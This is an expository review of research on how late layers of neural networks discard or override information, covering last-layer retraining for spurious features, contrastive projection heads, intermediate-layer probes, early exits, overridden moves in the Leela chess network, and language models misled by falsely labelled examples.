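In Waterbirds, the test pictures contain familiar birds and backgrounds in new proportions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied larger changes, in which the test images come from a new domain, meaning a different source or style. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all but one of several domains, then froze it and fitted a new readout on all the domains, including the one left out. They call this "cheating" because labelled examples from a new domain would not normally be available.

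The new readout improved on the best existing methods by about 10–15%. It was usually about as accurate as a whole network trained on every domain, but about 5% less accurate on a few domains. Refitting the readout of a network that had only been pretrained did not reliably give good results. Unlike on Waterbirds, much of the useful information came from training on the related images.

This experiment shows that a good readout exists, but finding it took labels from the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also propose a method that needs no such labels. It rescales the activations of each training domain so that they have the same spread and are uncorrelated with one another. It then fits a single readout, constrained to give every answer the same probability on each domain's average activation. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. On the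 frozen features of trained networks, this method did as well as or better than earlier methods.

### Separate units for core and spurious features

Refitting works best when different units carry the core and spurious features, because the last layer can then reduce the weight on the spurious feature without losing the core one. Qiu and colleagues tested whether networks separate the two features this way. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature, the product of ten entries, determined the label, and the spurious feature, the product of four other entries, matched the label 90% of the time.

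In a network with 100 hidden units, some units developed large weights on the four spurious entries and kept them, while others later developed large weights on the ten core entries. Refitting the readout on balanced data sharply reduced the weights on the spurious units relative to those on the core units. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues fitted one readout for the core feature and another for the spurious one, and very few units had large weights in both.

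They also calculated how much the spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability λ and the network already makes the best use of it, the gradient on the core feature shrinks to

4λ(1 − λ)

times its size without the correlation. This is 0.19 for an agreement of 95% and 0.04 for 99%. The core feature therefore develops slowly but does not stop developing. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned it perfectly even at 99%.

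The spurious feature remained in the network after that. Let *c* and *s* be the strengths with which the core and spurious features contribute to the score, and suppose the core feature is always right. The average loss is then

−λ ln φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(c − s)

where φ turns a score into a probability. For λ = 0.95, the best value of *s* is 2.94 when *c* is 0 and 1.57 when *c* is 3. In the second case every answer is right, but the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99% when the spurious feature agrees and 81% when it does not. Qiu and colleagues write that *s* goes to zero as *c* grows without limit. Minimising the formula gives a different result, because *s* levels off at half its original value, about 1.47. Training therefore has even less reason to remove the spurious feature than they suggest.

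### Units that respond to both

Qiu and colleagues point out that their core and spurious features are completely separate, which may not be true of real data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for mixed units in a network that classifies pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training pictures showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues therefore had to paste patches into existing pictures to test the network on malignant lesions with patches.

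| Test pictures | Accuracy, original readout | Accuracy, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new readout found many more of the malignant lesions, but it is doubtful that the patches had caused the original errors. The original network did equally well on malignant lesions with and without a patch, although the pasted patches may have looked too different from real ones to mislead it. The training data contained more than seven times as many benign pictures as malignant ones, but the new readout learned from equal numbers of each. Much of the change looks like a shift in the cut-off between benign and malignant, which would also explain why the new readout was less accurate on benign lesions without a patch.

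The new readout still responded to patches, which raised its accuracy by 18 points on benign lesions and 13 points on malignant ones. Since every malignant picture with a patch was a composite, the readout may have learned to treat traces of the pasting as a sign of cancer.

Maps of where individual units respond in the picture suggest another reason why the patch keeps some influence. Some units responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present, and the new readout kept some of these units. The readout cannot recover the lesion's signal from a unit in which the patch has displaced it. If the unit added the two signals instead, the readout could subtract the patch's share by using another unit that responds only to patches. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that their results may not hold for other datasets.

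### When the core feature is the noisier one

Training can also make features worse for the new readout than they were after pretraining. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, trace this to noise, meaning the extent to which a feature and the label disagree in the training data. They analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from a core and a spurious feature. If the noise in the two features has variances η_c² and η_s², the training loss is lowest when the core feature's share of the weight is

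α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

Because the network has fewer hidden units than inputs, it stores mixtures of features. If the core feature's noise has four times the variance of the spurious feature's, the core feature makes up only one fifth of the mixture. A new readout can restore it by multiplying the mixture by five, but this also multiplies the spurious part, which is pure noise once the correlation is gone. Ye and colleagues prove that refitting gets close to the lowest possible error when the core feature is much less noisy than the spurious one, but that the error can be many times larger when the core feature is much noisier.

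To test this, they flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds so that they matched the birds less often, while the background still disagreed with the label in 5% of the training pictures. They then compared new readouts on the pretrained network before and after it was trained on the birds. Training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were flipped, and was already harmful at 6%. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. On a version of Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on the noise in the two features.

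The bird classifier in the worked example also has a core feature that is noisier than the background feature. Refitting the last layer works there only because the two features reach it separately.

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to keep some features fixed while training on the labels. They freeze a copy of the pretrained network, extract the main directions along which its activations vary, and train the remaining features in the usual way. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy after refitting was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

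### How balanced the data must be

Assembling balanced data requires knowing which feature is misleading and labeling some examples accordingly. Kirichenko and colleagues say that nearly all competing methods also use such labels, at least to choose training settings. They mention later work that avoids the labels by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the original network has a high loss.

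Wrongly labelled examples also have a high loss, so this approach may be vulnerable to label noise. Ye and colleagues tested an older method, Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with more weight on the first one's mistakes. When they flipped 10% of the Waterbirds labels, worst-group accuracy after refitting fell from 93.3% to 78.6% with Just Train Twice, and from 95.0% to 87.6% with ordinary training.

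The new data does not have to be exactly balanced. In the worked example, if the background matched the label in 80% of the new examples, its weight would be ln 4 = 1.39. The bird's weight of 2.20 is larger, so the prediction would still follow the bird whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would again be 90% whatever the background. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that refitting gained most from the first small amount of balanced data.

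## What the last layers discard under a single objective

A refitted readout can use only the information that the last layer still contains. Some networks lose information before the last layer because the training objective rewards removing it. Contrastive training is the clearest example because researchers decide in advance which differences between images the network should ignore.

### Contrastive training and its projection head

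Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a method that trains an image network without labels. It makes two altered copies of every image by cropping, recolouring and blurring at random, and the network learns to match copies of the same image. An encoder, usually a ResNet-50, turns each copy into an activation *h* of 2,048 numbers. A small network known as the projection head then turns *h* into a list *z*, usually of 128 numbers. For copies *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

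ℓ_ij = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is cross-entropy with the matching copy as the correct answer. After training, researchers throw the head away and use *h* for other tasks.

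With 4,096 images in a batch, each copy has one match and 8,190 non-matches. Suppose τ is 0.1 and all non-matches have similarity 0. If *z* is the same for both copies of an image, the loss is 0.32. If also recording the copies' colours in *z* lowers the similarity between them to 0.8, the loss rises to 1.32. Training therefore pushes the head to remove information about the alterations, even if another task needs it.

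To check this, Chen and colleagues trained small non-linear probes to identify the alteration from the activations before and after the head. For the last three rows of the table, they had also trained the network with rotation, noise and an edge filter.

| Property | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
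| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

In this test, the head's input and output both had 2,048 numbers, so the losses do not come from shortening the activation. A linear classifier for ImageNet classes was also more than 10 percentage points more accurate using the head's input than using its output.

Training with a head preserves useful information in the layer below it. When Chen and colleagues trained without one, the classifier on *h* scored more than 10 points lower. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reports that even a head with random, frozen weights gives better features than no head. A frozen head cannot learn what to remove, so the benefit of a head does not depend entirely on what it learns.

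Doing better at the contrastive task can make the features worse for classification. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raised SimCLR's accuracy at matching copies from 87.8% to 90.5% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 64.4% to 59.7%.

### Changing what the objective ignores

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase for cutting off a network's last layers before using the network for another task. They attached a three-layer head to a ResNet-50, trained it with several objectives, and fitted linear probes for ImageNet classes at each layer. With self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, probe accuracy fell by as much as 30 points between the encoder's output and the end of the head. It rose across the same layers when the network was trained on ImageNet labels.

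They then changed SimCLR's objective by pairing two images from the same class instead of two copies of one image, while keeping the loss formula the same. The probe for ImageNet classes was then much more accurate on the head's output than on its input, so cutting off the head no longer helped with that task. A third version, which needed no labels, paired images that another trained network placed close together. This considerably reduced the advantage of cutting off the head on several tasks.

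This is good evidence that the objective determines what the last layers discard. The labels gave the network extra information, but both of the layers being compared benefited from it. But the result does not show that a broader objective is better. Matching by class is a narrow objective, which rewards the network for ignoring every difference within a class. It worked because the later task also depended on class. An earlier layer's advantage depends on the mismatch between the objective and the later task, and a narrow objective is mismatched with more tasks.

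The same effect occurs in ordinary supervised training. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict the rotation of rendered 3D objects under a movable lamp. Probes for rotation did best at the last layer, but probes for properties such as the lamp's position did best three to five layers earlier. In another experiment, they trained a network on 250 ImageNet classes. The last layer was best for those classes, while an earlier layer was best for other sets of 250 classes.

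The best layer to cut at depends on the task. For a SimCLR network, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet, but the first layer of the head was best for satellite images and for CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes. It also depends on how the network was optimised, since a supervised network that had overfitted its training data was about equally accurate at every layer. When Bordes and colleagues kept the ImageNet task but corrupted the test pictures, a supervised network's average error was 58.0% at the first head layer, 59.0% at the last and 63.3% at the encoder's output, so cutting the whole head would have increased the error.

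### Strong features below the output of a large encoder

*Perception Encoder* (2025) finds a similar decline in a network with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. This network was also trained with a contrastive objective, but it learned to match images with their captions, first on 5.4 billion pairs and then more briefly on video. The researchers froze the network and tested its layers on classification, questions about images, and spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. For comparison, they ran the same tests on AIMv2, an encoder trained partly by captioning, and DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder known for spatial tasks.

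Intermediate layers of the Perception Encoder matched or came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks. In almost all cases, performance then fell steeply towards the output. The fall was smaller for tasks more like matching images to captions, and the last layer was especially poor at grounding (locating the object that a phrase describes).

In experiments on a smaller version, several changes to the training recipe together raised the best layer's score for object detection by almost 10 points on the standard measure, mean average precision. The last layer's score stopped improving after the first few changes. A larger batch and a more aggressive optimiser helped the network fit the contrastive loss but did not improve the best layer. The paper suggests that the last layers work as a decoder that assembles a summary of the whole image for comparison with the caption,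 which requires little detail about where things are.

The researchers next connected different layers to a language model through a small adapter and trained the encoder further on 20 million samples. The table gives the average score in each category. Captioning uses a similarity score that can exceed 100.

| Layer | Reading text, charts and documents | Captioning | Other image questions | Video questions |
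|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

The paper uses layer 47 because it has the best average, 78.1 compared with 75.9 for the last layer. Questions about text, charts and documents account for all of that difference. On captioning, the task most like the original objective, the last layer is slightly better.

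For the final version, the researchers removed the last three layers and trained the remaining layers together with the language model on 70 million samples, solely to predict the next piece of text. Afterwards, the new last layer performed best in every category, including grounding. The training data contained no grounding examples, which suggests that the tuning carried existing features forward to the output. On text and documents, which the training data did cover, the tuned network beat the best layer of the original, so the tuning probably also improved the features for those tasks.

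### Middle layers of language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of a transformer's attention. They used each layer's activations as summaries of texts in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates small margins, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones.

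To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measure how widely activations spread over different directions. In its most common form the measure is

S = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

where λ_i is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the *i*-th principal direction. *S* is zero if all activations lie along a single line and log 8 if they spread evenly over eight directions. In Pythia, which predicts the next word, *S* dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepens during training. Skean and colleagues interpret this as the network filtering out detail and keeping the broader content.

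They argue that predicting the next item causes the dip and the strong middle layers. Of five image transformers tested on ImageNet classes, only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had its best layer in the middle. ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE improved through the last layer.

Next-item prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last, even though BERT is trained to fill in masked words and shows only mild changes in *S*. The result for DINOv2 also depends on the test. *Perception Encoder* found that DINOv2's performance on reading text in images peaked in the middle layers and dropped considerably by the end. ViT was trained on class labels, so a test on classes suits its last layer particularly well. These five models also differ in much besides their objectives, whereas Bordes and colleagues changed only the choice of pairs.

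If an earlier layer does better than the last layer on another task, that is evidence that the last layer is specialised, not that the network has made an error. Pythia's last layer has to rank possible next words, and being good at grouping texts by topic as well would not necessarily improve its predictions. To find results that a network computes but then loses on its own task, researchers have to compare its layers on that task, one input at a time.

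### Right early and wrong at the end

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, an early study of this kind, Kaya and colleagues call it "overthinking" when an image classifier could have answered correctly before its last layer. Each of their six internal classifiers shrinks a layer's output by pooling neighbouring values, then applies a single layer of weights. When they froze a network, they trained only these classifiers.

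An internal classifier was right and the last layer wrong on 4% of all images in a task with 10 classes, 13% in one with 100, and 14% in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

These counts use the correct label to pick the layer, and the internal classifiers gave the lost answers an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers. Kaya and colleagues suggest that early layers recognise the most prominent object and later layers pick up misleading details. They illustrate this with 46 images that only VGG-16's first internal classifier got right. Random guesses would have been right on about 21 of the network's 4,135 errors, so 46 images are weak evidence for the explanation.

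A network can stop at the first classifier that is confident enough without using the label. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at the most favourable confidence threshold. "Joint" means that Kaya and colleagues trained the whole network and its internal classifiers together from scratch.

| Network | Original | Frozen, early stopping | Joint, best internal classifier | Joint, early stopping |
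|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 60.3% | 59.6% | 61.8% |

In the frozen networks, stopping early raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, far less than one would expect from the number of lost answers. Kaya and colleagues report an improvement of up to 8%, but this is a relative gain and comes from the jointly trained VGG-16. Joint training mainly made the internal layers better at the task.

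Overriding is much clearer in a deliberately sabotaged network, a VGG-16 trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%. Stopping early raised accuracy on these pictures to 84%. The late layers overrode a good answer because doing so lowered the loss on the training data.

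Even when all exits are trained together, later ones can misclassify images that earlier ones got right. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined MSDNet, a network designed to answer at several depths. On a 100-class image task, its average accuracy rose at every exit, but about 30% of test images were classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. Some of these may have been classified correctly again by the final exit. For about a quarter of the images, the probability of the correct class fell by at least 0.5 between an earlier exit and a later one.

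### Making information available and making the output use it

Kaya and colleagues' joint training is an example of deep supervision, which adds losses for classifiers at intermediate layers. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write the total objective as

L_total = L + Σ α_i L_i

where *L* is the loss at the final output, *L_i* the auxiliary loss at layer *i*, and α_i its weight. The original Inception image network had two such classifiers, about one third and two thirds of the way through, each with a weight of 0.3. Its designers used them to help the training signal reach the early layers and discarded them afterwards.

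An auxiliary loss at layer *i* depends only on the layers up to *i* and on its own classifier, so its gradient with respect to every weight in the later layers is zero. This auxiliary loss can make information available at layer *i*, but only the final loss trains the later layers to use it. Multi-task training, which gives a network a separate output for each task, has a similar limit. The shared layers must carry what every task needs, as in Hermann and Lampinen's networks trained to output two planted features, but each output still learns only from its own loss.

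An auxiliary task can still change the main output by making a feature more reliable. In the bird classifier example, the background had a weight of 2.94 and the bird feature had a weight of 2.20. Suppose the designers add an output that names the species. If the bird feature stays 90% reliable, the weights stay the same, and the main output still follows the background when the two disagree. If the extra task makes the feature 99% reliable, its weight rises to ln 99 = 4.60 and the main output follows the bird, although a probe would detect the bird in both cases.

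Jazbec and colleagues take a more direct approach by changing how the network combines its results. They set negative class scores at each exit to zero and multiply the scores across all exits so far. A class that scores zero at one exit therefore stays at zero, while a class with strong scores at every exit gains probability. Without retraining, this made the probability of the correct class much less likely to fall at later exits. Average accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks and rose on some, including the one with 100 classes. Most of the correct answers that appear and disappear between exits are therefore hard to recover without knowing the label.

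## A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

When an inner layer of an image classifier gives the right answer and the last layer a wrong one, the inner layer may have recognised the object or merely guessed. The two are easier to tell apart in chess, where a strong move often works only because of the moves that follow it, and researchers can test whether a network has represented those later moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Its network sometimes ranks the winning move first at an inner layer but outputs a different one. Their 2026 revision examines these cases with a logit lens, probes, patching, ablation and steering, and tests whether the training objective causes them.

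### The network and its training

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 95 million weights. Its input is the current position and the seven before it. Every layer produces an activation of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

The network has readouts called heads. The policy head gives every legal move a probability. It turns each square's final activation into two lists of numbers, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. An ordinary move's logit is the dot product of the "start" list for the square it leaves and the "end" list for the square it reaches. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

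In normal play, the network guides a search through possible continuations. At each position *s*, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where *P* is the probability from the policy head, *N* counts how often the search has tried a move, *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions it reached that way, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy head favours, but it keeps returning to any move that turns out well.

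Leela learns by playing against itself. The policy head learns to predict, in a single pass through the network, what share of its visits the search gave to each move. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues mostly studied Leela without the search, taking the policy head's most probable move as its answer.

### Reading a move from every layer

The ordinary logit lens assumes that later layers only add to a running sum. Leela's layers also rescale the sum after each addition:

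h′ = LayerNorm(α h + F(h))

where *F* is the attention or MLP part of a layer and α is a constant of about 2.34. To read a move from an inner layer, Sandmann and colleagues set *F* to zero in all later layers, kept the rescaling, and passed the resulting 64 activations through the policy head. They also removed the constants that the later rescaling steps would add. Keeping these constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They did not use a tuned lens, because its training penalises disagreement with the final output, which was what they wanted to measure.

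They then let the policies from the input and all 15 layers play one another. The Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, but only to 1,117 by layer 11. It then rose to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the last layer. Under the standard Elo formula, the last layer's 598-point lead over layer 13 means scoring about 97% of the available points against it. The last layer improves general play more than any other, even though many winning moves stop being the top choice there.

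### How the network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had already found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that Leela's network represents future moves. They studied positions with a forced line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move (the third move of the line). Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Some attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

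The policy head scores a move from the activations of only two squares, so information about a later move elsewhere on the board must first reach one of them. One attention head in layer 12 does this by copying information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) identified more such heads.

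### Forgotten puzzles

A chess puzzle is a position from a real game with a known winning line. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move has the highest probability at some inner layer but not at the last one.

The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a public chess site, and kept those whose solution was at least three moves long, hard to guess and forcing. A solution counted as hard to guess if a weaker network gave its first move a probability below 5%, and as forcing if that network gave the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. For forgotten puzzles, they also required Leela's full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they selected 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved.

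The hindsight problem applies here because any inner layer can count under the definition. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. An early layer that favours captures will put some of these moves first without any calculation.

Layer 13, the second-to-last, ranks the right move first in 3,781 (43.7%) of the forgotten puzzles. In the others, the right move had lost first place by that layer. Layer 13 also fails about 5,500 (23.3%) of the puzzles that the full network solves, so skipping the last layer would lose more solutions than it gained.

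### One position, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black is to move and the black queen is close to the white king. The queen can capture with check on f1, h2 or g3. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, finds a forced checkmate after the capture on f1 and rates every other move as losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table gives the probability of five moves at selected layers.

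| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen captures on g3 | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

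At layer 0 the network favours captures by the queen, including losing ones, so its correct first choice there is weak evidence that it has worked out the right move. Between layers 11 and 12 the winning capture becomes much more probable than the two losing ones, which is consistent with what the look-ahead head in layer 12 does. The last two layers then move most of the probability to retreats.

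The look-ahead still affects the network's output. When Sandmann and colleagues blocked the transfer of information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, the final probability of the winning capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

### Evidence that the network had looked ahead

To test this across many puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues altered each board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that Leela's network rated the winning move much lower but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then copied one square's activation at a time from the altered position into the original and measured the fall in the winning move's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the move's final probability.

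They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's destination square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The head in layer 12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, setting the weight between the two destinations to zero had a larger effect than setting all the others to zero. The effect was often modest, exceeding 1.5 in log-odds in only a little over a tenth of puzzles.

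These results show that look-ahead supports the right move, but not that the move ranks first because of it. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13 ranked the right move first. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them when the single weight was removed, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed. Also removing the matching weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can take other routes, so these figures are lower bounds on how often the ranking depends on look-ahead. Many of the inner solutions therefore depend on it, but the tests don't show how many others come from a simpler preference for captures and checks.

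The probes provide weaker evidence because, on forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to give them the destination square of the correct first move. The probes then identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. This shows that someone who already knows the first move can decode the third from the network.

### What the value head adds

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head favors the position that follows the right move. This does not contradict the policy head's output, because the two heads evaluate different inputs. Researchers get the value head's preference by playing a move on the board and running the network again.

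At the puzzle position itself, the value head also misses the win. It gives an average winning probability of 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. The 21.6% is close to 23.0%, the average of the winning probabilities after every legal move, weighted by the policy head's probability for each move. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the right move, to which the policy head still gives some probability. The 97.0% therefore shows that the network can recognise the win one move later, but it is only weak evidence that the network recognised the win before choosing.

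### The shift towards safe moves

The last layer usually helps. It raises the median probability of the right move from 0.47 to 0.80 on solved puzzles, but lowers that probability from 0.26 to 0.16 on forgotten ones. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network instead plays a quiet move, without a capture, check or sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score properties such as king safety and threats. If Δc_m is the change in one such score after move *m*, a layer's preference for the property is

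Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives the move. For example, if a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference is 15 − 10 = 5.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This pattern is only a correlation with depth, so the researchers also intervened on the network.

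### Steering against safety

For each property and layer, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that property. They averaged this direction over many positions and added a multiple of the average to the activation of every square. They chose the multiple using half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half.

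The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13 and raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the strength fixed at its best value for the whole set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. The unsteered network fails all of the forgotten puzzles by definition, so steering could only improve that result, and the net gain on the general set is the fairer measure.

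Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. These rates imply that roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to recover. Part of the benefit must therefore come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which helps with puzzles regardless of what the inner layers have computed.

Two further results support the researchers' account. Three of the four safety-related properties worked better than expected from how well they pick out captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. When steering at layer 2 recovered a forgotten puzzle, the right move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log-odds arose in the last layer. This suggests that the early steering mainly weakened the late override.

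A preference for safe moves is thus a credible cause of many forgotten puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the mechanism behind it. The steered network's higher puzzle scores also do not show that it would play full games better, because safe moves are right more often in games than in puzzles.

### The training target on forgotten puzzles

The policy head learns to imitate a search, so it might fail a puzzle because the search would have failed too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle with its original training settings. On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of these puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the objective would have rewarded the right move.

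The table gives the cross-entropy between the search's visits and the policy read from each of the last two layers. Lower is better.

| Puzzles | Layer 13 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten (8,648) | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved (23,601) | 1.026 | 0.523 |

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the network and not from its objective. They attribute it to a prior, a learned tendency that is right on average in training but that the network also applies to positions where it is wrong.

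The conclusion holds for the target that the objective sets at each position. But training minimises the average loss over the positions that appear in it, and the researchers think these puzzles most likely did not appear in training. Even across the two sets of puzzles combined, the last layer lowers the average loss from 1.21 to 0.98. Training can therefore favour what the last layer does, even though it makes the network's output worse at thousands of individual positions.

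The narrow range of training positions remains a good explanation. A loss of 2.2 is large, so positions like these would have changed the weights substantially if they had been common in training. Alternatively, the last layer may have too little capacity to tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones without losing accuracy elsewhere. Retraining only the last layer on such positions, with the search's visits as the target, would help distinguish the two explanations.

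### What the search recovers

In the complete engine, the search corrects most of these errors. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, by the number of positions it is allowed to examine.

| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
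| Solved | Last layer | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The search succeeds because the value head evaluates the position after the right move as winning. When the policy gives that move a low probability, the search takes longer to find it but seldom misses it. A network that answers without a search cannot correct the policy's error in this way.

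Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations. The patching, ablation and steering experiments cover only one network, so it is not known whether a preference for safe moves causes forgotten puzzles in the other four.

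## Language models whose intermediate results are overridden, late or unused

In the chess network, the last layers often push a winning move out of first place, and language models can lose a right answer in much the same way. A language model may also compute an intermediate result at a layer too deep for the next step to use it, or store a result at one point in the text and not use it a few words later, which are failures that the chess puzzles do not reveal.

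### Overridden by false examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied what happens when those examples are wrong. Each prompt contained up to 40 short labeled texts, then a new text for the model to label. To make the examples wrong, the researchers swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review, for instance, was labeled "negative".

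They tested eleven models, each with at most 20 billion parameters, on 14 classification datasets. Much stronger models have since replaced these. The clearest results come from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given 40 examples, it was 28 percentage points less accurate when the examples' labels were false than when they were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was imitating them and not just making random errors.

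Measured with the logit lens, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, then rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Answers read after layer 16 were more accurate than the full network's on all but one dataset. The hindsight problem is small here because the researchers used the same layer for every input.

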